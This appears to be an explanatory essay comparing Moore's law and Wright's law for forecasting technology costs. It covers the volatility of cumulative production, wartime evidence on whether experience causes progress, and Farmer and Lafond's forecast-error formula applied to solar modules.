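For transistors and solar panels, the fitted exponent is within 1% of μ/r. For wind turbines, μ/r is about 1.5 times the fitted exponent because experience grew erratically. The standard deviation of its yearly logarithmic growth was 0.337, almost as large as the average growth.

Erratic growth matters because of how Lafond and colleagues fit the exponent. They multiply each year's change in log cost by that year's change in log experience, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared changes in log experience. If experience grows equally every year, the result is exactly μ/r. Otherwise, years of fast growth count for more. If cost falls no faster than usual in those years, the fitted exponent drops to about

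(μ/r) · r² / (r² + v²)

where v is the volatility of experience. This formula gives the last column of the table.

The fitted value for wind turbines lies between the two alternatives, and 18 yearly changes are too few to rule out either. The exponent for titanium sponge is close to μ/r and far from the value expected if cost depended only on the date, so its cost tended to fall faster in years when experience grew faster. Polystyrene shows no such tendency, and its exponent is even lower than the date alone would give. These two stand out among the 51 technologies, so part of the contrast between them may be chance. Still, they show that the laws can make different predictions when experience grows unevenly, and that the same law doesn't always fit better.

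### Why experience grows so smoothly

Annual production in these industries was often erratic. The yearly log growth of magnesium production had a volatility of 0.634, so output often rose or fell by half or more. The volatility of experience with magnesium was only 0.211.

Cumulative production fluctuates less than annual production because each year's production is a small part of the total. Suppose production of the invented device has been growing by 25% a year, and its manufacturers made 1,000 units this year, bringing the total to 5,000. At that growth rate, they would make 1,250 units next year and bring the total to 6,250. If a shortage of materials cuts next year's production by 20%, to 1,000 units, the total will be 6,000, only 4% lower than it would have been.

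If production resumes its 25% growth from the lower level, experience will be 7% below its old path after two years, 10% after three and 18% after ten. Because experience is the sum of all past production, a lasting drop in production affects it gradually over many years.

Lafond and colleagues derive a formula for this damping. They assume that production follows a random walk with drift, meaning that its logarithm rises by an average amount g each year, plus an independent random shock. In the long run,

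(volatility of experience)² = (volatility of production)² · tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between 0 and 1 here, so experience always fluctuates less than production. If G is the factor by which production grows in an average year, tanh(g/2) equals (G − 1)/(G + 1). At 25% growth this is 0.25/2.25, or one ninth, and its square root is one third, so experience is a third as volatile as production. At 3% growth it is about an eighth as volatile. Experience is smoother when growth is slow because cumulative production is larger relative to one year's output.

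Zadourian and Klümper (2017), in *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production*, rederived the formula from a more general theory and showed that it is an approximation that holds only when the shocks to production are small. With moderate shocks, experience fluctuates more than the formula predicts, and with very large ones it fluctuates less. The formula predicts that the volatility of experience is about 0.16 for magnesium and 0.08 for solar panels, but the measured values are 0.21 and 0.13. Lafond and colleagues still found that the formula worked fairly well across their data. Even where its estimate is too low, the measured volatility of experience is well below that of production.

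### When Wright's law can forecast better

Lafond and colleagues also derive the squared error to expect from each law. Suppose a forecaster fits the law to n yearly changes and forecasts h years ahead. For Moore's law, the expected squared log error is

K² · (h + h²/n)

K is the volatility of cost, or the typical size of its yearly departures from a steady decline. The term h represents future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The term h²/n comes from misjudging the rate of decline, since the effect of a small mistake in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast.

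For Wright's law, with future production known, the corresponding formula is

S² · (h + (h²/n) · R² / (r² + v²))

S is the volatility that remains after the law accounts for changes in experience, r is the average past growth of experience, R is its average future growth, and v is its past volatility.

If experience always grows at the same rate, R equals r and v is zero, so the last fraction equals 1. The two laws also leave the same shocks unexplained, so S equals K. This makes the formulas identical, so Wright's law has no advantage even if it is the true law and the forecaster knows future production exactly.

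If Wright's law is true, fluctuations in experience improve its forecasts relative to those of Moore's law. They make the last fraction smaller, because the effect of experience on cost is easier to estimate when growth rates vary widely. They also make K larger than S (K² = S² + w²v²), because cost changes that come from uneven production count as random under Moore's law.

For solar panels, S is 0.145, and w times v is 0.38 × 0.133, or about 0.05. Adding their squares and taking the square root gives a K of 0.154, almost exactly the measured 0.153. Uneven production adds so little to the other shocks that removing its contribution barely improves the forecast. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five yearly changes, the formulas give a typical log error of 0.84 for Moore's law and 0.75 for Wright's law. Wright's error is only about a tenth smaller, even though experience was more volatile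 for solar panels than for most products in the data. For beer, v is 0.016 and the advantage of Wright's law practically disappears.

If cost actually follows the date, fluctuations in production growth make Wright's law less accurate, because it adjusts the cost forecast for every unusual year of production. A hindcast can therefore favour one law over the other only when production grows unevenly.

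In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) examined the non-panel costs of solar installations, such as mounting, labour and permits, in 42 countries. They fitted several models to five-year windows of data and forecast the later costs. A version of Moore's law, a version of Wright's law using each country's own experience and another using the world's experience were again about equally accurate, and for the same reason. Solar capacity had grown exponentially within countries, and national totals had risen along with the world total, so the date and both kinds of experience were nearly interchangeable. Costs also moved together so closely across countries that the 42 series provided only about as much evidence as five independent ones.

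Baumgärtner and Farmer preferred the model with world experience because of how countries' costs moved relative to one another, not because of the accuracy of its central forecasts. The two national models assume that each country's costs follow a separate path, so they should drift further apart over time. In the data, a country with unusually high or low costs tended to move back towards the world average within several years. This is evidence that countries learn from one another or share the same source of progress, but it doesn't show whether that progress comes from production or from time.

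### A slowdown in solar production

The two laws' forecasts for solar panels diverge if the growth rate of experience changes. If past trends continue for ten years, experience will grow 24-fold and both laws predict that cost will fall to 30% of its starting level. If the growth rate of experience instead halves, from 0.318 to 0.159 a year in logarithms, experience will grow only 4.9-fold. Moore's law still predicts that cost will fall to 30%, since exp(−0.121 × 10) is 0.30, but Wright's law predicts that it will fall only to 55%, since exp(−0.380 × 0.159 × 10) is 0.55.

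Halving the growth rate of annual production has a smaller effect. Annual production is still high compared with the total produced so far, so experience keeps growing quickly for some years. The table shows unit cost as a percentage of its starting level.

| Year | Moore | Wright, growth of annual production halved | Wright, growth of experience halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
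| 1 | 89 | 89 | 94 |
| 5 | 55 | 63 | 74 |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 55 |

The ties in hindcasts are little help in choosing between these forecasts. When production grows steadily, the laws would tie whether experience lowers costs, costs simply fall with time, or falling costs attract buyers and so raise production. A tie therefore supports using either law while production keeps growing as before, but it is very weak evidence about what happens when production speeds up or slows down. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few such cases to tell. AI forecasters face the same difficulty when they choose whether to base a trend on the date or on computing power.

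Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so installation has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for replacing fossil fuels. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast, and regard the choice between the laws as still open, even after research on wartime production.

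A slowdown may already have begun. The International Energy Agency expects the world to install 547 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2026, down from 634 in 2025, which would be the first fall in more than a decade (Øvrebø, 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). The agency expects growth to resume in 2027 but forecasts only 632 gigawatts of installations in 2030, about the same as in 2025. If production stays that flat, Wright's law will predict a slower and slower fall in cost.

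This could be a useful test because the main cause seems to be outside the factories. China changed its electricity market in 2025, so owners of solar plants now have to sell their power at much lower prices. But weak demand may lead manufacturers to sell panels at a loss, and panel prices would then fall for reasons unrelated to either law.

One industry is also unlikely to settle the question. In the example where the growth of experience halves, the forecasts differ by 0.61 in logarithms after ten years. Solar costs typically depart from their trend by about 0.15 a year, which adds up to about 0.48 over ten years if the departures are independent, so a cost halfway between the two forecasts would be unsurprising under either law. A firmer test would need many industries whose production changed pace at different times and for different reasons.

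## Whether experience causes progress

Governments often justify subsidies for a young industry by arguing that extra production will lower its product's cost until it can compete without help. This argument assumes that Wright's law is causal, so a government that plans to change production needs to know whether experience causes progress. A forecaster who expects production to keep growing as before can ignore this question, because the time and experience laws then give nearly the same forecasts.

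### From a learning curve to a subsidy

The argument for the subsidy has four premises:

- Making more units lowers unit cost, because people learn from the work or because production leads to research and better equipment.
- The fitted learning rate measures only this effect, and not the effect of lower prices on sales.
- Nothing else that lowers cost grew in step with experience.
- Extra production has the same effect when a government causes it as when ordinary buyers do.

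If all four are true, doubling experience with a product whose fitted learning rate is 20% will cut its unit cost by 20%.

There is good evidence that factories improve with experience. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes a study by Levitt, List and Syverson of a car plant in its first year after a major redesign. The defect rate fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales as cumulative output grew, although the plant's equipment hardly changed. In one case, staff traced a bad fit between two parts to variation in a moulded component and fixed it by adjusting the plastic. When a second shift started after a week's training, its defect rate on its first full day matched that of the first shift. This suggests that the knowledge lay more in the plant's procedures than in individual workers' skills.

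It is much harder to tell how much of a fitted learning rate comes from this kind of learning. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) raises three objections to attributing the whole rate to experience.

Reverse causality is one possible explanation for the link between experience and falling cost. If cost falls for any reason and producers pass on the saving, sales rise and experience grows faster. Clancy imagines a solar industry where cost falls on a fixed timetable and each 20% price cut doubles sales. The learning rate there appears to be 20%, but subsidizing production would not lower cost.

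Another objection is that the fitted curve leaves out other sources of progress, such as discoveries in other industries or improvements in a country's economic institutions. These accumulate over the same years as experience, so a regression on experience alone attributes their effects to experience.

The obvious remedy is to add a time trend to the regression, but experience usually grows so smoothly that the estimates become unstable. Lafond and colleagues cite Papineau's study of renewable energy, where adding a time trend sharply reduced the estimated effect of experience. They also cite the car plant study, where the estimated effects of time and experience had opposite signs in the weekly data but not in the more plentiful daily data.

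### How Nordhaus's model inflates the learning rate

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined these problems in a small model. It has one equation for unit cost y and one for annual production q:

y = y₀·x^(−b)·exp(−at)

q = q₀·y^(−ε)·exp(dt)

As before, x is experience and t is the date. The exponent b measures the true effect of experience, and a is the yearly fall in log cost from everything else. The elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Demand would grow at the rate d even at a constant price, for example because incomes rise. In the model, price equals unit cost and producers sell everything they make.

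Suppose production grows exponentially, so that experience grows at the same rate, r. Cost then falls at the rate a + br, and this fall feeds back into demand, so that r = d + ε(a + br). Solving for the two rates gives

yearly fall in log cost = (a + bd) / (1 − bε)

yearly rise in log experience = (d + εa) / (1 − bε)

These formulas require bε to be less than 1, since otherwise cheaper products and growing experience would feed each other without limit. By Sahal's identity, the exponent that a researcher would fit to the data is the ratio of the two rates:

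w = (a + bd) / (d + εa)

The fitted exponent w equals the true exponent b only if a is zero, which means that only experience lowers cost. Otherwise w exceeds b by a(1 − bε)/(d + εa), so the learning curve overstates the effect of experience. If demand also grows only because the price falls, d is zero and w is 1/ε. The learning curve then measures only how buyers respond to price, regardless of how much experience lowers cost. In Clancy's example, ε is about 3.1, so w is 0.32, which corresponds to a learning rate of 20%.

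The invented device from earlier shows how large the mistake can be. Its cost falls by 10% a year, its production grows by 25% a year, and its fitted learning rate is 28%. Suppose that ε is 1 and that demand would grow by 12.5% a year at a constant price. Each row of the table assumes a different cause of the decline in cost, but all of them produce exactly the same records of cost and production.

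| True learning rate | Yearly fall in cost from other causes | Fitted learning rate | Cost after a programme doubles experience at once, starting from 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 28% | 100 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 28% | 90 |
| 28% | 0% | 28% | 72 |

A government that trusted the fitted rate would expect the programme to bring the cost down to 72 dollars in every case. It could not learn which row was true from more years of the same steady growth. Nordhaus also added a time trend when fitting real data, and some of his estimates changed by more than a factor of ten.

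Real costs also fluctuate around their trend, and these fluctuations can make experience appear to reduce costs when it does not. Lafond and colleagues report a simulation by Thompson in which cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next. When demand responded to price, regressions still showed an effect of experience. A lasting run of low costs raises sales, so experience climbs above its trend while cost is below its own. This could mislead even a researcher who allowed for a time trend. Thompson calls the link between unit cost and cumulative output one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that there is too little direct evidence that learning by organisations explains it.

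### American production in the Second World War

To separate the effects of time and experience, a researcher needs products whose output changed unevenly and for reasons unrelated to their cost. American military production in the Second World War nearly meets both conditions.

American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because of the war, not because weapons got cheaper. In 1940, price was one of twelve criteria that officials used to award contracts. By March 1942 they had dropped it and cut the list to three: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the most difficult work, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that the criterion was victory rather than low costs.

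Cost still had some influence. The armed forces may have favoured the cheaper of two similar airplanes, and an efficient supplier could hope for further orders. But most American manufacturers were doing war work, many of them near full capacity, so the government had little freedom to choose the cheapest. Orders also changed with battlefield needs. For many products, they rose very quickly, levelled off and then fell, whereas peacetime production tends to grow exponentially.

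Ford built 3,773 M-20 armoured cars over 26 months, an average of 145 a month. Production began in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 cars a month by September. By the spring of 1944 output had dropped sharply, and it never returned to the peak. The hours of labour per car still fell more or less continuously, and they lie close to a straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales.

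If the scale of production had been the main cause, as Goddard argued, labour per car should have risen when output collapsed. The M-20 is weaker evidence against a decline that depends only on time, because the date and cumulative production both kept advancing. Lafond and colleagues therefore combined many products in three sets of data:

- Monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, of which 124 cover aircraft, 5 cover ships and 23 come from Ford's archives, mostly for motor vehicles.
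- The unit cost of 523 military products, each at one early and one late date between August 1942 and August 1945. Most of the costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
- Ten monthly indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches, from January 1942 to August 1945.

American factories had made many of these products, or similar ones, before the war. The researchers had to estimate this earlier experience, and they could not assume that production had grown exponentially, as most studies do. Instead, they compared prewar and wartime production in broad categories. For example, they estimated that American factories had made about 60,000 airplanes before the war and 300,000 during it, a ratio of 0.20. Factories built 680 P-61 fighters during the war, so the researchers treated them as if they had already built 136. The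 ratios in their online appendix (2021) range from zero for aircraft bombs to 1.99 for trucks, which civilian factories had made in large numbers.

### The split between experience and time

The main regression relates monthly changes in cost to monthly changes in experience:

change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log experience) + noise

The constant a measures the decline that would have occurred if experience had not grown. In the labour data, log hours per unit fell by an average of 0.066 a month while log experience grew by 0.201. The estimated b is 0.217, so experience accounts for 0.217 × 0.201, or 0.044, of the monthly fall. The remaining 0.022, a third of the total, is attributed to time.

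The table gives the results from the 2020 working paper, with the exponents converted to learning rates. For the 523 products, which have only two cost figures each, the researchers used the change between the two dates instead of monthly changes.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Monthly fall in cost due to time | Share of the fall due to experience |
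|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 2.2% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 7% | 4% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 0.4% | 46% |

Adding a time trend lowers the learning rate in all three datasets, as Nordhaus's model predicts, but experience still has a sizeable effect. Current monthly output has almost no effect once the regression includes time and experience. This result is stronger evidence against Goddard's law than the law's poor short-term hindcasts, because many wartime products went through large cuts in production.

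The three estimates are not equally reliable. The effect of experience on labour hours is large compared with its margin of error. For the 523 products, the effect is statistically significant in the main regression, but not in an alternative one that compares average growth rates across products. The contract price estimate uses only seven series, because the researchers left out the overlapping totals and the branch that bought ordinary goods such as clothing, whose prices rose. The effect of experience on contract prices is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. It disappears when each branch is given its own time trend, although the margin of error is then too wide to rule out the original estimate.

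Experience and time were still correlated in wartime, at 0.81 in the labour data, 0.59 for the 523 products and 0.86 in the price data. An older study of the chemical industry reported correlations above 0.9 among time, production and experience, so the wartime data make the effects of time and experience easier to separate, but not completely. The published article (2022) concludes that the two mattered in "roughly similar proportions", and the evidence does not allow a much more precise estimate.

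The split between experience and time also depends on assumptions about pre-war experience. The working paper did not correct the labour data for pre-war experience, and other assumptions often gave time a larger share, so the two-thirds share for experience may be too high. However, Lafond and colleagues found that time's share could exceed about 70% only under implausible assumptions.

Another weakness of labour hours as a measure of progress is that a factory that buys more machines needs fewer hours per unit, even if the total cost stays the same. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined a large shipyard that built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War and a classic example of learning by doing. Much of the rise in output per worker coincided with more capital per worker and with lower quality, which he measured by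 a ship's chance of developing dangerous fractures. The data on unit costs and contract prices include spending on capital, and in both, experience accounts for a smaller share of progress than it does in labour hours.

In these regressions, "experience" covers anything that grew with a product's own output, including research on how to make it, and "time" covers progress that happened regardless of that output, so neither is a complete explanation. Military research grew quickly during the war, but the researchers had no monthly figures on it for individual products, so both estimates may include some of its effect.

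### Progress without growing experience

Other evidence suggests that cumulative production explains at most part of technological progress. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Funk and Magee that technologies improved significantly before commercial production began. Production experience cannot explain that improvement, though it might still drive most of the progress after a product reaches the market, when laboratory research may matter less. Magee and colleagues also found that performance improved exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, but this is weaker evidence because patents don't measure production.

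Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle is a more direct test, because its output fell before the war ended. It delivered a record 362 bombers in March 1944 and began converting to the newer B-29 the next month. Contrary to Wright's law, labour per airplane rose 39% from its August low, reaching 21,357 hours in December, when the plant delivered only 100 bombers.

Mishina explained the data better with current monthly output and the plant's highest monthly output so far. Unlike cumulative production, this record stays the same during a cutback. When the regression included both, the record's exponent was 0.44, while that of cumulative production was only 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

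The plant's history supports this result. Boeing had equipped it to build 75 bombers a month, and 96% of the wartime investment was in place by the end of 1942. The workforce had peaked that February, and inexperienced recruits replaced many of the skilled men. To build nearly five times as many airplanes in the same space, managers had to move work through the plant faster. Average production time fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. Mishina concludes that people at the plant learned by having to reach new rates of output, and learned little from repeating a familiar rate. If so, a subsidy would lower cost by raising production to new levels, but not by merely keeping factories busy.

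The switch to the B-29 is the main reason to doubt this conclusion. Mishina acknowledges that the confusion it caused could have hidden further learning, though he thinks the smaller scale of production explains the rise in hours. The M-20 is also evidence against his conclusion, because labour per car kept falling long after output had peaked. Lafond and colleagues say that his rejection of cumulative production does not hold in their larger collection of data.

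### From wartime factories to other industries

This evidence makes it likely that experience causes some progress, but the wartime estimates do not give a learning rate for other industries. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design. Boeing built only 134 of its 6,981 B-17s before it froze the basic design. A modern learning curve for solar panels or memory chips covers many successive designs, and the improvements between them may come more from research than from production.

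New designs also make unit costs harder to compare. Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017) studied manufacturers in India and found that unit costs in research-intensive industries tended to rise with cumulative production. Costs probably rose because the products got better, but this looks like a failure to improve when progress is measured by cost per unit.

Wartime producers also worked under unusual incentives. The government renegotiated contracts to leave a "fair profit", typically between 5% and 13%, so a company had less to gain from cutting costs than it would in a competitive market. But it also had a customer who would buy almost everything it could make. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, points out that commercial aircraft makers face many uncertainties that military producers do not. It isn't clear whether these differences made the effect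 of experience larger or smaller in wartime than in peacetime.

Some products became much cheaper as experience grew, while others hardly responded. Lafond and colleagues therefore recommend subsidising production only where a product's own history shows a favourable link between experience and cost. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but reverse causality would also produce such a link.

Clancy uses these shares to estimate that extra production would have delivered at most two-thirds of a learning curve's apparent progress, and perhaps only two-fifths. But the roughly equal split is specific to the war, because experience's share depends on how quickly experience grows. In the contract price data, it doubled about every 20 months. If the same estimates applied to an industry whose experience grew by 25% a year, experience would account for only a third of the fall in cost. With the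 estimates for the 523 products, it would account for a fifth.

Even a rough split can change a forecast considerably. Suppose half the past fall in solar panel costs came from experience and half from time. If the growth rate of experience then halved for ten years, cost would fall to about 40% of its starting level, compared with 30% under Moore's law and 55% under Wright's law. The same reasoning applies to AI if growth in computing power slows. Taking the split from other industries avoids the overfitting that spoiled the Nordhaus formula's hindcasts, but it assumes solar manufacturers learn much as the wartime factories did.

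## How large the forecast errors are

A ten-year forecast of solar panel prices typically misses by about a factor of two. For a technology that improves several times faster and has only six years of records, the typical miss is more than a factor of eight. Both figures come from a formula that Farmer and Lafond derived for Moore's law and tested on 53 technologies. Its inputs are how volatile the technology's cost is, how long its record is and how far ahead the forecast extends.

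### A trend line or a random walk

Researchers have traditionally fitted Moore's law as a fixed trend line. In this model, the logarithm of cost each year equals the value on the line plus a random deviation, which is independent of the deviations in other years. If a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive than its trend this year, the best forecast for next year is back on the line. A forecaster who knew the line exactly could predict the cost in twenty years as accurately as the cost next year.

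Farmer and Lafond treat cost as a random walk with drift instead. If y is the logarithm of unit cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) − μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly fall in log cost. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation K is the technology's volatility. If a shortage raises cost by 20%, cost is then expected to fall at the usual rate from the new, higher level. The increase is permanent unless a later shock cancels it.

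Shocks therefore accumulate, so after ten years the cost reflects ten of them. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of time. This happens even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly.

Most cost records are too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish a trend line from a random walk. The evidence for the random walk is that its forecasts were more accurate on average than the trend line's, and its errors grew with the forecast horizon as the theory predicts.

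### Deriving the formula

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes in cost, and so m + 1 years of data, and wants to forecast τ years ahead. (These are the n and h of the earlier formulas.) The natural estimate of the drift is the average of the m yearly falls. When they are added up, the costs in the middle years cancel, so the estimate depends only on the first and last observations:

estimated μ = (first y − last y) / m

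The forecast starts from the last observed cost and subtracts the estimated drift τ times. The log error has two parts:

error = τ × (estimated μ − true μ) + sum of the next τ shocks

Each yearly fall in the record contains one shock with variance K², so the average of m of them has variance K²/m. Multiplying the mistake in the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The future shocks contribute K² each, or K²τ in total. The shocks in the record and the shocks still to come are independent, so the variances add:

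error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

A longer record reduces the τ²/m term but not the τ term. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, is as long as the record, m. With five yearly changes in the record, a 20-year forecast has a τ of 20 and a τ²/m of 80, so four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the trend.

The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, K. A short record sometimes shows too little volatility by chance, and a forecaster who relies on it will then expect errors that are too small. When Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the estimated volatility, the result follows Student's t-distribution, which has more extreme values than the normal distribution. The average squared error in these units is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times as large as it would be if the forecaster knew the true K, where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. This factor is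 2 for five yearly changes and 1.07 for 33.

### Shocks that carry over into the next year

The formula so far assumes that each year's shock is independent of the previous year's. In the data, a year of unusually slow progress tended to precede another. Averaging alone can create this pattern. Many of the annual figures are averages over the year, so a price rise in the autumn affects the average for that year and the next.

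To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's fresh disturbance. The error variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

Setting θ to zero gives the simpler formula. If θ is positive, forecast errors are larger because each shock affects cost when it arrives and again a year later, so changes in consecutive years tend to reinforce each other. With long records and distant horizons, the error variance rises by a factor of about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63.

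### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, meaning that a test on the full record rejected zero drift at the 10% level. They used every run of five yearly changes to forecast all the later years on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and the main results use the 6,391 that extend no more than 20 years ahead.

Technologies with long records supply a disproportionate share of the 8,212 forecasts, as they did in the contest over 62 technologies. Milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 2,701 of them. At a horizon of exactly 20 years, only nine technologies have enough data, and milk supplies 54 of the 121 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively, but the evidence at the longest horizons still comes from very few products.

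Because the forecasts overlap, ordinary significance tests don't apply. The researchers instead simulated thousands of data sets that followed the random walk model, with the same record lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real technologies, and ran the same hindcasts on them. This showed how much the results could vary by chance.

The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Setting θ to 0.63 made the predicted errors match the actual ones at almost every horizon, although the errors one and two years ahead were still somewhat larger than predicted. The errors also followed Student's t-distribution, with little sign of more extreme misses than it predicts.

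The value of 0.63 is harder to justify directly. Farmer and Lafond also estimated θ from each technology's own record, and the average was only about 0.25. In their simulations, a θ of 0.25 fitted the distribution of real errors so poorly that chance was an unlikely explanation, with p-values between 0.1% and 1.1%. A θ of 0.63 passed the same test, with p-values of 16% to 21%. This is weaker support than it seems because they had chosen 0.63 to match the size of the errors, although a single value had to fit 20 horizons at once.

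Very short records give poor estimates of θ, which could explain the difference. The value of 0.63 may also make up for something the model leaves out, such as occasional changes in the drift, since the data contain several clear breaks in trend. Lafond and colleagues, who use the same kind of noise for Wright's law, say they include it partly to raise the theoretical errors to the level of the observed ones. A forecaster can reasonably use 0.63 as an empirical correction without believing that shocks carry over that much.

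As the record used for the fit grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, the forecast errors shrank about as much as the formula predicts. If rates of improvement changed often, old data would be misleading and longer records would soon stop helping. This result is some of the best evidence that a technology's drift is fairly stable, although the comparison could include only products with long records.

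The researchers found no statistically significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, but a handful of technologies supply most of the data at those horizons.

### Solar modules ten years ahead

Farmer and Lafond applied the formula to solar modules, the finished panels without the other parts of an installation. They had 33 yearly changes up to 2013, with a drift of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead, the calculation is:

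- τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/33 = 13.0
- The whole expression in square brackets, with θ = 0.63, is 2.62 × 13.0 − 1.26 = 32.9.
- Dividing by 1 + θ², or 1.397, gives 23.5.
- Multiplying by K², or 0.0225, gives an error variance of 0.53.

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.53, or 0.73. Since exp(0.73) is 2.07, one standard deviation is about a factor of two. It would be a factor of 1.7 with independent shocks and 1.9 with a θ of 0.25, so the disputed value of θ has a fairly small effect on the result.

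Solar modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. At a drift of 0.10, the central forecast for 2023 is 30 cents in 2013 money. The actual price should be between 15 and 62 cents about two times in three, and between 7 cents and $1.29 about 19 times in 20. The central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more that year than in 2013.

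### Faster technologies are more volatile

Technologies that improved faster also had less predictable costs. Across the 53 technologies, a straight line fits the relationship well:

K = 0.02 + 0.76μ

This line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. Milk had a drift of 0.02 and a volatility of 0.02, compared with 0.45 and 0.38 for DRAM and 0.84 and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, the extreme case. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern. They suggested that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

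For a technology whose log cost falls by 0.4 a year, a 33% fall in cost, the straight line gives a volatility of 0.32. A curve that the researchers fitted on logarithmic scales gives 0.26, so 0.3 is a reasonable value. With six years of data, m is 5. For a forecast ten years ahead, τ + τ²/m is then 30 instead of 13, and the standard deviation of the error in log cost is 2.14, which is a factor of 8.5 in cost.

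The table separates the effect of high volatility from the effect of a short record. Each entry is the factor corresponding to one standard deviation, with θ = 0.63.

| Years ahead | K = 0.15, 33 yearly changes (solar) | K = 0.15, 5 yearly changes | K = 0.3, 33 yearly changes | K = 0.3, 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
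| 20 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 10 | 51 |

The length of the record hardly affects the forecast error one year ahead. Twenty years ahead, the error for the fast technology ranges from a factor of 10 to a factor of 51, depending on the length of the record. The last column understates the error for anyone who has to estimate K from the same five changes.

The central ten-year forecast for the fast technology is a 55-fold fall in cost, and one standard deviation on either side runs from about 6-fold to about 460-fold. The error looks less severe when measured in the time the technology takes to reach a given cost. An error of 2.14 equals a little over five years of progress at 0.4 a year, while the solar error of 0.73 equals about seven years at 0.10 a year. Because volatility rises with drift, fast technologies have much larger errors in cost than slow ones, but not necessarily larger errors in timing.

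### How the solar forecasts turned out

In the solar forecast described earlier, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error band from 3 to 12 cents. The best available figures for that year cover large solar plants rather than home systems. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports two estimates of the global average: 5.7 cents from the International Renewable Energy Agency and 4.9 cents from the research company BNEF.

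Nagy and colleagues noted that electricity from large systems typically cost about two-thirds as much as from home systems. On that basis, their forecast implies 4 cents for large plants, with a range of 2 to 8 cents. The actual cost was 1.2 to 1.4 times the central forecast and well inside the range. The comparison is rough, since the two-thirds ratio may have changed. The forecast was also in an earlier year's dollars, so the true error was probably a little smaller.

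The module forecast that Farmer and Lafond published in 2016 seems to have erred in the other direction. Way and colleagues report that the cost of complete solar systems, which include modules, inverters, mounting and labour, fell from $2,393 per kilowatt in 2014 to $883 in 2020, or to 37% of its starting level. With a drift of 0.10, it would have fallen only to 55%. Farmer and Lafond had observed that the other parts of a system were getting cheaper more slowly than modules, so module prices probably fell at least as fast as system costs.

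The logarithm of the system cost ended 0.40 below the path implied by the module forecast. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.53 for modules six years ahead, so solar's unexpectedly fast progress was an error of less than one standard deviation. This is weak support for the error bands, because bands twice as wide would also have contained the result.

### Experts, energy models and simple laws

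In a broader comparison, Meng and colleagues found that Moore's law and Wright's law predicted the 2019 costs of six energy technologies better than surveys of experts did. The technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water). The researchers tested one method based on expert surveys and four based on the laws, at horizons of up to ten years.

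The laws' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the laws did. This looks like overconfidence, since the experts' ranges had missed the 2019 costs more often.

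The central cost forecasts for 2019 were too high for five of the six technologies, meaning they underestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found that forecasts were slightly too optimistic at long horizons. Both results can be true because Farmer and Lafond studied 53 mostly industrial products over many decades, while the six technologies are related energy technologies studied over a few recent years. CORDIS suggests that new climate policies and market forces sped up progress in those years. Correcting for the bias found in either sample would have made forecasts worse in the other.

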